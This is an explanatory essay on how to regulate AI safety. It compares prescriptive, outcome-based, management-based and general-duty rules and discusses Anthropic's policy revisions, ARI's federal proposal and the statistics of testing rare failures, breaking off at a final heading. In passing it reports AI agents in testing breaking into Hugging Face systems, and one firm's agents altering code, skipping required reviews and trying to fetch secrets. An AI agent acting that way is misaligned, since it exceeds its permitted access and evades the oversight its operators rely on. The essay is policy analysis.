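# Can detailed rules for AI systems prevent harm in advance? The positions and the regulatory record

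## What makes a rule prescriptive, and how a rule prevents harm

Safety regulation consists of binding commands that governments use to try to keep useful but dangerous activities from harming workers, the public and the environment. Governments have long issued such commands to pipeline operators, car makers, chemical plants and food processors, and in the 2020s they began to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the argument has been about frontier AI, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines as general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing systems.

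To prevent harm from AI, lawmakers can tell a developer exactly which precaution to take, or set a required result and leave the method to the developer. They can also require the developer to look for dangers in its own work and deal with them, or hold it liable for any harm it causes. The sharpest dispute is over detailed commands. Politicians often call for "guardrails" on AI, by which they tend to mean fixed limits. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that fixed limits require a regulator to know the right actions and outcomes in advance, and that AI is too varied and changes too fast for anyone to know them.

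### Four designs

A careful classification of the options came from outside the AI debate. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, to compare "prescriptive" and "performance-based" safety rules for industries where accidents are rare and catastrophic. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), the National Academies committee concluded that the two labels were part of the problem and sorted rules by two plainer questions instead.

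One distinction is whether the rule commands a means or an end. A means-based command requires the firm to do or avoid something, for example to fit a certain valve, keep certain records, or inspect equipment at set intervals. An ends-based command specifies an outcome the firm must achieve or prevent. For example, it may require that everyone inside a building can leave within a given time.

The other is how directly the command addresses the harm. A micro-level command targets one contributor to the harm or one causal pathway, a chain of events by which a hazard leads to harm. A macro-level command directs the firm's attention to the harm itself. The US road safety agency uses both levels. Its hundreds of vehicle safety standards deal separately with lights, stability, brakes and occupant protection, each a factor in road deaths. For fuel economy, the agency sets an average that a maker's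 whole fleet must reach and leaves weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the maker.

Two questions with two answers each give four designs.

| Design | Usual label | Example from industry | Illustration: an AI agent that enters outside computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Prescriptive | Install a particular type of valve | Test agents' hacking skills only on machines with no route to the internet |
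| Micro-ends | Outcome-based, performance-based | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level | Show that no agent reaches an outside machine in 1,000 supervised trials |
| Macro-means | Management-based | Establish, run and revise a safety management programme | Identify how agents could reach outside machines, choose controls, monitor them and revise them |
| Macro-ends | General duty, liability | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Do not let agents enter computers without permission, and pay for the damage if they do |

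A prescriptive rule requires a firm to take or avoid a specific action, or to use a specific design, to address one cause of harm. An outcome-based rule requires the firm to reach or avoid a stated result and leaves the method open. A management-based rule requires the firm to run a system that identifies, reduces and monitors its own risks, usually in a repeating cycle of planning, acting and checking. A general duty is a broad obligation not to cause a harm, and authorities and courts enforce it mainly after the harm has occurred or through liability.

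Some commands do not fit neatly into one category. A rule requiring workers to wear protective equipment that has passed a fire test contains both a means and an end. A duty to publish information counts as micro-means if its purpose is to inform consumers, and as macro-means if its purpose is to make the firm notice its own contribution to the problem.

The term "prescriptive" applies here to a single command. One law can contain many commands of different designs, and all the commands that apply to an industry make up its regulatory regime. Coglianese and Crum point out that the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and elsewhere requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. Calling the whole Act either prescriptive or flexible would therefore describe only part of it.

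### Why the usual labels mislead

The National Academies' chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* observes that "prescriptive" often has a negative connotation and "performance-based" a positive one. A bigger problem is that both terms are ambiguous. Some professionals call the requirement to run a safety management system performance-based because firms can choose their own equipment and routines. But the requirement sets no level of performance, so a firm that analyses its risks, writes the plan, trains its staff and audits itself can comply even if its accident rate doesn't improve. Such a rule is also prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since it requires managers to manage in a particular way and allows no alternative.

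Writing on AI has inherited this confusion over terms. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) treats "performance-based", "outcomes-based" and "principles-based" as names for one approach and puts management-based regulation under a separate heading. Schuett and colleagues list performance-based, outcome-based, goal-based and management-based regulation as other names for principle-based regulation. In the Academies' map of common labels, "outcome-based" appears next to the general duty, and "performance-based" appears in two cells.

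A legislator voting on a bill described as outcome-based may believe that it requires developers to reach a certain level of safety, when it only requires them to write a plan and follow it. Cary Coglianese, who sat on the committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, complain in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that such labels have been accompanied by simplistic lists of advantages and disadvantages. Coglianese is also the first author of the case for leashes, so he contributed to both the framework and one side of the AI dispute, although the framework favours no design.

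### One hazard under four rules

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, running programs and opening network connections. One hazard is that it may access computers without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, 700 agents carried out the attack, out of around 1,200 that should have had no contact with one another.

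Suppose a prescriptive rule allows tests of hacking skill only on machines with no route to the internet. An inspector can easily check compliance by looking at how the machines are connected. The drafter has the harder job of working out beforehand that agents get out through the test network and that cutting the network stops them. If an agent gets out some other way, such as from a machine on which an engineer uses it for everyday coding, the firm can fully comply with the rule and the break-in can still happen.

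The drafter of an outcome-based rule needs to know how to tell whether an agent is contained, but not how to contain it. This is hard to measure. A thousand trials cover only the tricks the testers thought of. Even if the trials are independent and typical of real use, 1,000 trials without an escape are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300 escapes in 100,000 runs. Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators can specify results well for general-purpose systems, because the outputs of concern may be too numerous, too hard to define or impossible for an outsider to monitor. They are more hopeful about narrow systems. For example, regulators can test an AI-assisted brake in the same way as any other brake.

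A management-based rule makes the firm responsible for finding the ways harm could occur, since it knows its own agents and networks better than any official does. In the opinion piece *Cyber security*, Miller describes what his company, HelmGuard, found when it began monitoring its own agents. They had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved outside software, and one had tried to fetch secrets from live systems. All of this happened 50 to 100 steps into a task. This is one company's account of itself, but it is hard to imagine a ministry drafter listing those events in advance. HelmGuard looked because it wanted to know, but a firm that wants only to satisfy an auditor can write an impressive plan and look less hard. The regulator needs expert staff to notice this.

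The general duty requires no foresight from government. If the agents break in, the developer pays. The Academies give several reasons why this may be too weak: firms may believe that the accident will not happen to them, bankruptcy and insurance limit what they stand to lose, and misconduct may earn more than the penalty costs. The committee adds that liability after the event may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic. The HelmGuard agent that went after the secrets caused no damage, so a duty that applies only after damage would not have covered it.

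Legislators can combine these rules, and regulators do so in practice. The committee studied how four countries regulate pipelines and offshore oil and gas, and found targeted requirements used alongside management systems.

### Three distinctions that people confuse

A rule can be specific, preventive or economy-wide without being the other two, but in debates about AI, "prescriptive" often means all three.

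How specific a rule is depends on how much its text settles in advance. Schuett and colleagues use the example of a motorway. A limit of 70 miles per hour fixes the permitted speed when lawmakers adopt it, while "drive at a reasonable speed" leaves the judgment to the driver, and then to an official who reviews what the driver did. Most real requirements fall somewhere between the two, and a requirement can become more or less specific as knowledge improves. Rules about means and rules about ends can each be specific or general. A numerical emissions limit is specific about an end, while "take appropriate security measures" is general about a means. Where a law is general, the detail often comes from a technical standard, a detailed specification, usually written by a standards body, that the law can use to show what compliance means. A firm may therefore have very little discretion under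 a loosely worded statute if an exact standard accompanies it.

The timing of a rule is a separate matter. An ex-ante requirement applies before any harm has happened, so a driver at 90 miles per hour has broken the limit even on an empty road. "Ex post" can describe either a duty that arises only after harm or a sanction that follows a breach, and a speeding fine is ex post only in the second sense. Schuett and colleagues use the second sense when they classify enforcement for frontier AI. Fines, liability and withdrawal from the market are ex post, while licences, compulsory insurance and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting) are ex ante. For prevention, the question is whether the duty exists before the harm does. Fear of liability can also prevent harm in advance, as in the Academies' example of maintenance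 staff who put out a wet-floor sign so that nobody slips.

Rules also differ in reach. A sectoral rule governs one field of use, such as cars, medical devices or hiring, and that field's regulator makes or enforces it. The United Kingdom takes this approach to AI and has no single AI statute. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that AI is a general-purpose technology and that nearly all of it should be regulated at the point of use. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, a joint letter from the technology and business departments (DSIT and DBT), ministers asked 19 regulators to publish plans for AI in their fields and report on them every year. A government spokesperson has since warned against assuming that the existing framework will always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further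 AI regulation* (2026).

Sectoral rules can be as exact as a brake test or as loose as the five principles that the British government proposed for its regulators. Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* sets out these principles, which include fairness and accountability. Sectoral rules are poorly suited to runaway agents, because an agent can enter a bank's computers from a laboratory that no banking regulator supervises. An essay in the Observer raises the related worry that nobody in London can yet say who will be responsible for agents outside every existing regulator's remit.

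### Four conditions for prevention

A detailed rule prevents harm by breaking a causal pathway before the pathway reaches its end. Four conditions have to hold together.

Somebody in government must foresee the pathway to harm. The Academies explain that this is difficult in hazardous industries because catastrophic risks can come from interactions among conditions that are hard to anticipate and may exist at only one site, so the regulator will not know of them. Coglianese and Crum add that AI developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and that the systems keep changing. These are good reasons to doubt that rules can prevent dangers nobody has seen yet, but they apply much less to known dangers, as Coglianese and Crum acknowledge. They suggest that a rule might well require a chatbot to give details of a crisis hotline when a user asks how to commit self-harm, and such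 a rule can be part of a broader duty to manage risk.

The requirement must then block the pathway to harm. Lawmakers can identify a danger and still write a rule that doesn't prevent it. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. Such a ban addresses a real danger, but a model can still learn to discriminate from other variables that correlate with race, such as postal codes. The ban may even cause harm if it stops developers from checking their models for discrimination.

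A rule can prevent harm only if firms comply with it. The case for detailed rules is strongest here, because an official can check compliance by comparing a firm's conduct with the text. But this helps little if nobody checks, and finding a test machine disconnected on the day of an inspection doesn't prove much about the rest of the year. Schuett and colleagues also warn of a box-ticking attitude, in which firms satisfy the text and stop thinking about the danger.

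Finally, the rule must still fit when the technology changes. A prescriptive rule gives a firm little room to adopt a better method without a waiver or repeal. Rules that rely on a proxy, a measurable feature used in place of the risk itself, can also become outdated. The best-known proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has rescinded, used 10<sup>26</sup>. Schuett and colleagues note that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so they regard such thresholds only as a first filter. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute, dangerous systems will fall below an unchanged threshold.

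### An illustration with numbers

These figures are invented and serve only to show how the conditions combine. Take the rule that confines tests of hacking skill to disconnected machines, and consider the break-ins that would happen without it. Suppose that the regulator has foreseen the pathway in 90% of cases, that the requirement would block it in 85%, that the firm complies in 80%, and that the rule still fits the technology in 90%. If the four conditions are independent, so that success in one makes success in another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

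0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.55

The rule stops about 55% of break-ins, even though each condition holds at least 80% of the time. It would stop 66% if each of the four conditions held 90% of the time, and 41% if each held 80% of the time.

The assumption that the four conditions are independent is strong and probably false. A regulator with a large and expert staff is likely to foresee more, draft better, inspect more often and revise sooner, so failures would tend to occur together and protection would be higher than the product of the four rates. Protection can also be lower than the product, because the requirement that blocks a pathway most firmly may also cost firms the most, which gives them the strongest reason to evade it. Without the assumption, the four figures imply only that protection is between 45% and 80%. The upper limit is the rate of the weakest condition, and the lower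 limit is what remains if the failures (10, 15, 20 and 10 in every 100) never coincide.

Regulators rarely rely on one detailed rule, and using several raises the estimated protection. Two rules of this quality would stop about 80% of break-ins if they failed independently, and three would stop about 91%. But rules from the same regulator don't fail entirely independently, because they all miss any pathway the regulator hasn't thought of. With foresight at 90%, no number of additional rules can raise protection above 90%.

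The other designs also have weaknesses. A management-based rule relies on the firm rather than the regulator to foresee harm, so it depends on the firm's diligence and on an auditor who can judge it. A general duty depends on the firm's fear of liability. These weaknesses are hard to quantify because catastrophic failures are too rare to provide enough data. The Academies suggest that regulators collect data on near misses instead, but caution that such data may be too weakly correlated with the risk of major accidents to support an enforceable target.

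## The case for detailed, binding rules

Supporters of detailed rules for AI value them because a company knows before it acts what the law requires, and an inspector can check the company's conduct against the text. They also argue that a developer can weaken its own safety policy when competition tightens, but cannot weaken a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has made this case to Congress. Its president, Brad Carson, compares AI companies with carmakers, banks and drug companies, which already work under clear federal rules.

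A requirement can be binding without being detailed, so the two properties need separate arguments. Developers have changed their own promises, which is evidence that requirements should be binding. The argument for detail depends more on whether detailed rules make compliance easier to inspect and save the work of deciding each case from scratch.

### What ARI and its allies want from Congress

In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball call for a "rules-based and enforceable" federal law that would restrain officials as well as companies. By their account, the Trump administration created a licensing scheme in practice in June 2026, when it limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI's full plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), says the administration's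 criteria for holding back models are unspecified. A developer can't know how to satisfy unspecified criteria, so a published rule would help developers too.

ARI's plan would cover developers that have begun to train a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive hacking; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomous behaviour, including loss of control. For each risk, the developer would state how it tests for the danger and why those tests suffice, which test results or model behaviours trigger a response, and when it will notify the federal authorities. A regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and revise them periodically, and no revision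 could lower the public's safety margin.

Federal staff would test the models and examine the developer's practices. ARI wants a standing team to do the examinations, like the one the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. Staff could learn from a test that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, and from an examination that the developer never ran the test.

This proposal combines types of regulation that the National Academies distinguish. The duty to maintain a framework is management-based, while the regulator's minimum standards could prescribe precautions or require particular results. ARI leaves the wording of those standards to the regulator, which would decide how detailed they are.

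On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate. The organisations included ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. The signatories asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further. They cited that summer's incidents with groups of AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. The letter makes demands but offers little argument about how the rules should be designed. A law that set binding results and left the method open would meet those demands as well as a prescriptive one.

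The signatories warned that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. The heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump the same month. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits. A Brookings commentary proposes much stronger control. Every frontier model would need a government licence, which would depend on audits against standards from a neutral technical agency.

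### How Anthropic rewrote its promises

Haykel and Kimball write that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them, but give no details. Anthropic's changes are easy to follow because the company publishes a log of them with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The company called each set an AI Safety Level. It described the second and third levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research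 blog, note that the old policy included a commitment to pause. In its own log, Anthropic describes a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had loosened parts of the policy before. In October 2024 it decided to reassess models after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of improving the tests. It also dropped fixed numbers from its test methods, such as spending 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities, because new research could make them obsolete. In March 2025 it gave up a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

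In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards and narrowed that level's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that someone trying to build a weapon would be more likely to trick a public model into ignoring its restrictions than to steal the model.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the central promise. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do from those it thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

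Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no promise to delay in a close race against developers with weak safeguards, where the temptation to cut corners would be greatest.

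The new version also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside expert must review the report if it covers highly capable models and omits important information. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". The chief executive and another officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April, 37 days after version 3.0.

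In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its doubts weakened the case for asking other companies to do the same. It had also hoped that governments would act as models became more capable, but political priorities had shifted to competitiveness and growth. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to put in place. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

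The policy document adds that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It also says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

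Anthropic says the old policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But the history strongly supports ARI's view that binding law is needed. Anthropic withdrew an unconditional promise largely because its competitors might not make the same one. A law that bound all of them would remove that reason, though a US statute would not bind a foreign competitor. Anthropic itself thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

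The same history gives less support to detailed rules. Anthropic found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers that developers make a strong case that their systems are safe. A statute copied from the 2023 policy would have required test methods that Anthropic abandoned after 13 months for technical reasons. Anthropic admits that its newer approach has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

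A law would also have to deal with the ambiguous thresholds. ARI would place the burden of doubt on the developer by halting further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. That rule is clear, but if biological tests remain as inconclusive as Anthropic found them, it could hold back models for a long time without anyone knowing whether they are dangerous.

### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying it

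The argument for detail has an economic version. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards by a court or an official. A motorway speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow's terms can confuse readers of the AI debate, because the "standards" that ARI wants a regulator to publish in advance are rules in his sense. "Open standard" is a clearer name for what he calls a standard.

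A rule costs more to write than an open standard, because somebody has to work out in advance what people should do, but a standard costs more each time anyone applies it. A company pays for advice on what an official is likely to accept, and the official then has to work out what the standard requires in that particular case. Kaplow also expects that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires than to follow a standard whose meaning is decided only after they have acted.

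The number of applications therefore decides which is cheaper. The break-even point is

extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving each time someone applies it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each case, while an open standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each case. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $90,000 per case, so it breaks even after 100 cases.

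| Applications before the rule needs rewriting | Total cost of the detailed rule | Total cost of the open standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10.2 million | $3 million |
| 100 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 5,000 | $60 million | $501 million |

Under the model, rules are clearly the better choice for software that screens job applicants. If regulators have to assess 5,000 hiring tools, they will face the same questions thousands of times, such as how to measure whether a tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, so it makes sense to answer them once and publish the answers.

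A detailed rule is harder to justify for frontier AI. Five developers with four assessments a year each would produce 20 applications a year, so the rule would have to last five years to pay for itself. If the regulator had to replace the rule after two years, the rule would have cost $10.4 million for 40 applications, compared with $5 million for the open standard. Published decisions could also make an open standard cheaper over time, since later companies and officials can rely on them.

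A detailed rule could still be worth its extra cost when there are few developers, because a dispute over a frontier model may be far more expensive than one over a hiring tool. If the rule saved $2 million per assessment, it would recover the extra $9 million after five assessments.

These sums leave out the harm that the law fails to prevent, which for frontier AI could matter much more than the cost of lawyers and officials. If each missed danger caused $1 billion of damage, the saving of $90,000 per application would disappear if the detailed rule missed 9 more dangers in every 100,000 applications than the open standard did. If the rule missed 9 fewer, perhaps because companies understood it better, its advantage would double. Nobody can measure such a small difference for frontier AI, so nobody can use Kaplow's model to decide between rules and standards there.

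Kaplow's analysis answers a common complaint about rules, that they catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. He separates the question of when a law's content is decided from the question of how complex the law is. A rule can contain many distinctions, and a court can apply an open standard crudely, but critics tend to compare a simple rule with a subtle standard. A rule that treats very different AI systems alike may need more detail, though critics often conclude that it needs less.

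### Objections and replies

A more detailed rule can also become outdated in more ways. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports a bill called the FRONTIER Act because it avoids "baking detailed technical standards into law". Licensed private organisations would instead judge whether each very large developer has an adequate framework.

ARI replies that the law can provide for its own revision. The regulator would review the minimum standards and the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, and would eventually define frontier models by what they can do. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their research is done by AI systems, and would report any material change within four business days. These reports would help the regulator see whether development was moving faster than the review cycle. The scheme would expire after nine years unless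 Congress renewed it.

Senior officials could order a developer to stop in response to a severe danger that the standards do not cover. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The emergency power is a reasonable answer to slow rule-making, but it relies on officials' judgment, within statutory criteria, for the dangers that are hardest to foresee. ARI's guarantee that safety margins never fall would also be difficult to apply. The regulator could relax an obsolete technical requirement only if the public remained as safe as before, and somebody would have to measure that. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that the measurement would often be inconclusive.

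To prevent box-ticking, ARI would have examiners check separately whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Accredited private auditors might eventually take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge adequacy. Examiners would also have to report any imminent severe danger that neither the standards nor the framework addressed.

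This would make box-ticking harder but sacrifice some of the simplicity that makes detailed rules attractive. An examiner needs much the same expertise to judge adequacy as an official needs to apply an open standard. ARI believes the government can maintain that expertise but probably cannot examine every developer and every risk continuously as the industry grows.

Critics also point out that the regulator knows less than the companies it regulates. ARI agrees that developers have the deepest technical expertise and wants the regulator to consult them, but says that "input is different from authorship". The regulator would combine developers' published commitments with independent research, its examiners' findings and analysis by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require all developers to adopt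 it in the next cycle.

The regulator could learn a good deal this way, but a developer might keep quiet about an expensive safeguard to avoid its becoming compulsory. Kaplow's model is of little help with this problem because the cost of compliance is public information in it.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has instead proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to a Council on Foreign Relations piece by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. That authority is a self-regulatory organisation that the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. A similar body for AI would have easier access to the industry's knowledge, but it could also let the industry write many of the rules that ARI wants the government to write.

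ARI describes federal standards as a floor and does not expect them to cover every danger. In its description, states could still legislate above that floor, and developers would remain liable under state law. The rule about testing hacking skill on disconnected machines could be one such minimum, alongside a broader duty to look for other ways an agent could get out. The regulator would then need to foresee only the danger the rule addresses, and conduct the rule does not mention would not automatically be allowed.

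This works only if compliance with the minimum does not excuse a breach of the broader duty. ARI would therefore give compliant developers no immunity and no presumption against liability. Developers would know what inspectors were going to check, but they could pass every inspection and still lose in court, so they would lose some of the certainty that supporters promise them.

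## The case for regulating results instead of methods

Lawmakers might do better to regulate damage directly if a developer can follow every detailed rule and still be liable for the damage its model does. Supporters of outcome-based rules would let the engineers who know the system choose the method. For example, a rule could require a car to stop within a certain distance, whether a person or a computer applied the brakes.

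### The argument from innovation

A rule that prescribes methods reflects the methods its drafter knew. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation, wants federal agencies to find "human-centric" regulations, written on the assumption that a person does the work, and replace them with performance-based standards. For example, a requirement to fit mirrors for the driver would make a driverless car more expensive without making anyone safer.

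Coglianese and Crum make a broader version of the argument. AI became powerful when engineers stopped writing out every step of a task and let systems learn from data. Coglianese and Crum see fixed rules as a return to writing out the steps. The analogy is loose, because a law can restrict what a developer does without programming its model. It also supports management-based rules, which Coglianese and Crum prefer, as much as it supports regulating results.

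If the law already forbids a result, it may not need to mention AI. A competition and consumer specialist makes this case in *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate*, a paper from the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government. The paper argues that existing law covers most uses of AI and that calls for new AI-specific rules are largely misguided. On this view, a shop that misleads its customers has broken the law whether it did so through a salesman or a chatbot.

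### Starting from the harm

*How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's October 2026 proposal in Homeland Security Newswire, would organise AI law around harms. It opens with two very different cases, the July break-in at Hugging Face and a wrongful death lawsuit over a 14-year-old who had used a role-playing chatbot heavily and died by suicide. Google and Character.ai agreed to settle the lawsuit in January 2026. US law has mostly dealt with such harms one technology at a time, as in the 2025 Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent.

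The proposal instead begins with the interests that AI can threaten and derives legal obligations from them, which would apply across systems, organisations and people. It names four interests and allows for more:

- privacy, when a system improperly collects or discloses personal information
- autonomy, when it manipulates people or encourages unhealthy dependence
- equality, when it discriminates
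- safety, when it causes physical, psychological or security harm

A law that regulates results would cover a new kind of product from its first day on the market. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* also favours measures that prevent actual harm over measures that reduce one contributing hazard, and criticises the habit of looking only at the model.

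But before an inspector can measure whether these interests are protected, somebody has to decide, for example, how much dependence on a chatbot is unhealthy and how to detect it. Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, asks about safety, "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" Until a regulator answers with a figure, a duty to protect these interests works much like a general duty.

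The four interests also belong mainly to individuals. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, raised this problem about a Canadian AI bill, according to openparliament.ca. She said the bill addressed whether a product could harm someone, but not what happens when autonomous systems trade on financial markets or run businesses. Many agents could together destabilise a market even if none of them had wronged an identifiable person.

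### What a braking test can show

Outcome-based rules work best when a system has one well-defined job. Coglianese and Crum, for example, would put an AI-assisted brake through an ordinary braking test. There is no comparable single test for a general-purpose model.

The difference lies partly in how well engineers understand the product. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h, which should also withstand one at any lower speed. Physics lets testers draw conclusions about crashes they haven't staged. No such theory exists for AI models, so a good score on one set of questions doesn't establish a limit on failures elsewhere. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the wording or format of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

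The other difficulty is the range of uses a single model can have. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, imagine a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to pass orders to the kitchen. A regulator could easily test that use. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a wrong answer could kill a customer, and the ordering test would not have covered those questions. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) adds that a model may later use tools that did not exist when the regulator certified it.

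Regulators could respond by testing only the applications. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), would regulate the use of AI in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, but not the development of models. This would make outcomes much easier to define, but it would not cover break-ins during a developer's own tests, like the one at Hugging Face.

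### How many trials a rare harm needs

Even a perfectly defined outcome may be impossible to verify if the harm is rare. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

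(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small.

To show a failure rate below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If each trial of an AI agent takes an hour, 1,000 copies running at once would need 125 days. That is feasible for software, though a substantially changed model would need new trials, and the trials prove little unless they resemble real use. One in a million may also be too high a rate, because an agent that carries out 100 million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day.

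Physical trials are much slower. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred during the test, the same calculation would require about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

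Injuries and crashes are easier to test because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough, and the fleet could drive that far in about two months. A regulator could therefore verify a limit on injuries before the cars went on sale, but verifying a limit on deaths would require years of public use.

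Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. A tester would then make small random changes to an input, such as a camera image, and each time record the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates highest. By fitting a bell curve to those scores, the tester could estimate how often the network would fail, even if it never failed in the trials. Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automated braking system. In earlier work on networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates came within 1% of the true figures.

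The shortcut requires fewer trials because it assumes a shape for the curve, but there are few data to check that assumption at the far end, where rare failures lie. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold, for instance when testers add random typing errors to text for a language model. The method also excludes deliberate attacks. It is promising for certifying a brake but much less convincing for a chatbot that people are trying to trick.

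Supporters of regulating results take aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the statistical rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure to prove this by testing, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft in the air all the time. Aviation's numerical target therefore also depends on rules about method. The DO-178 standard requires a fully traceable process for developing flight software.

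### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

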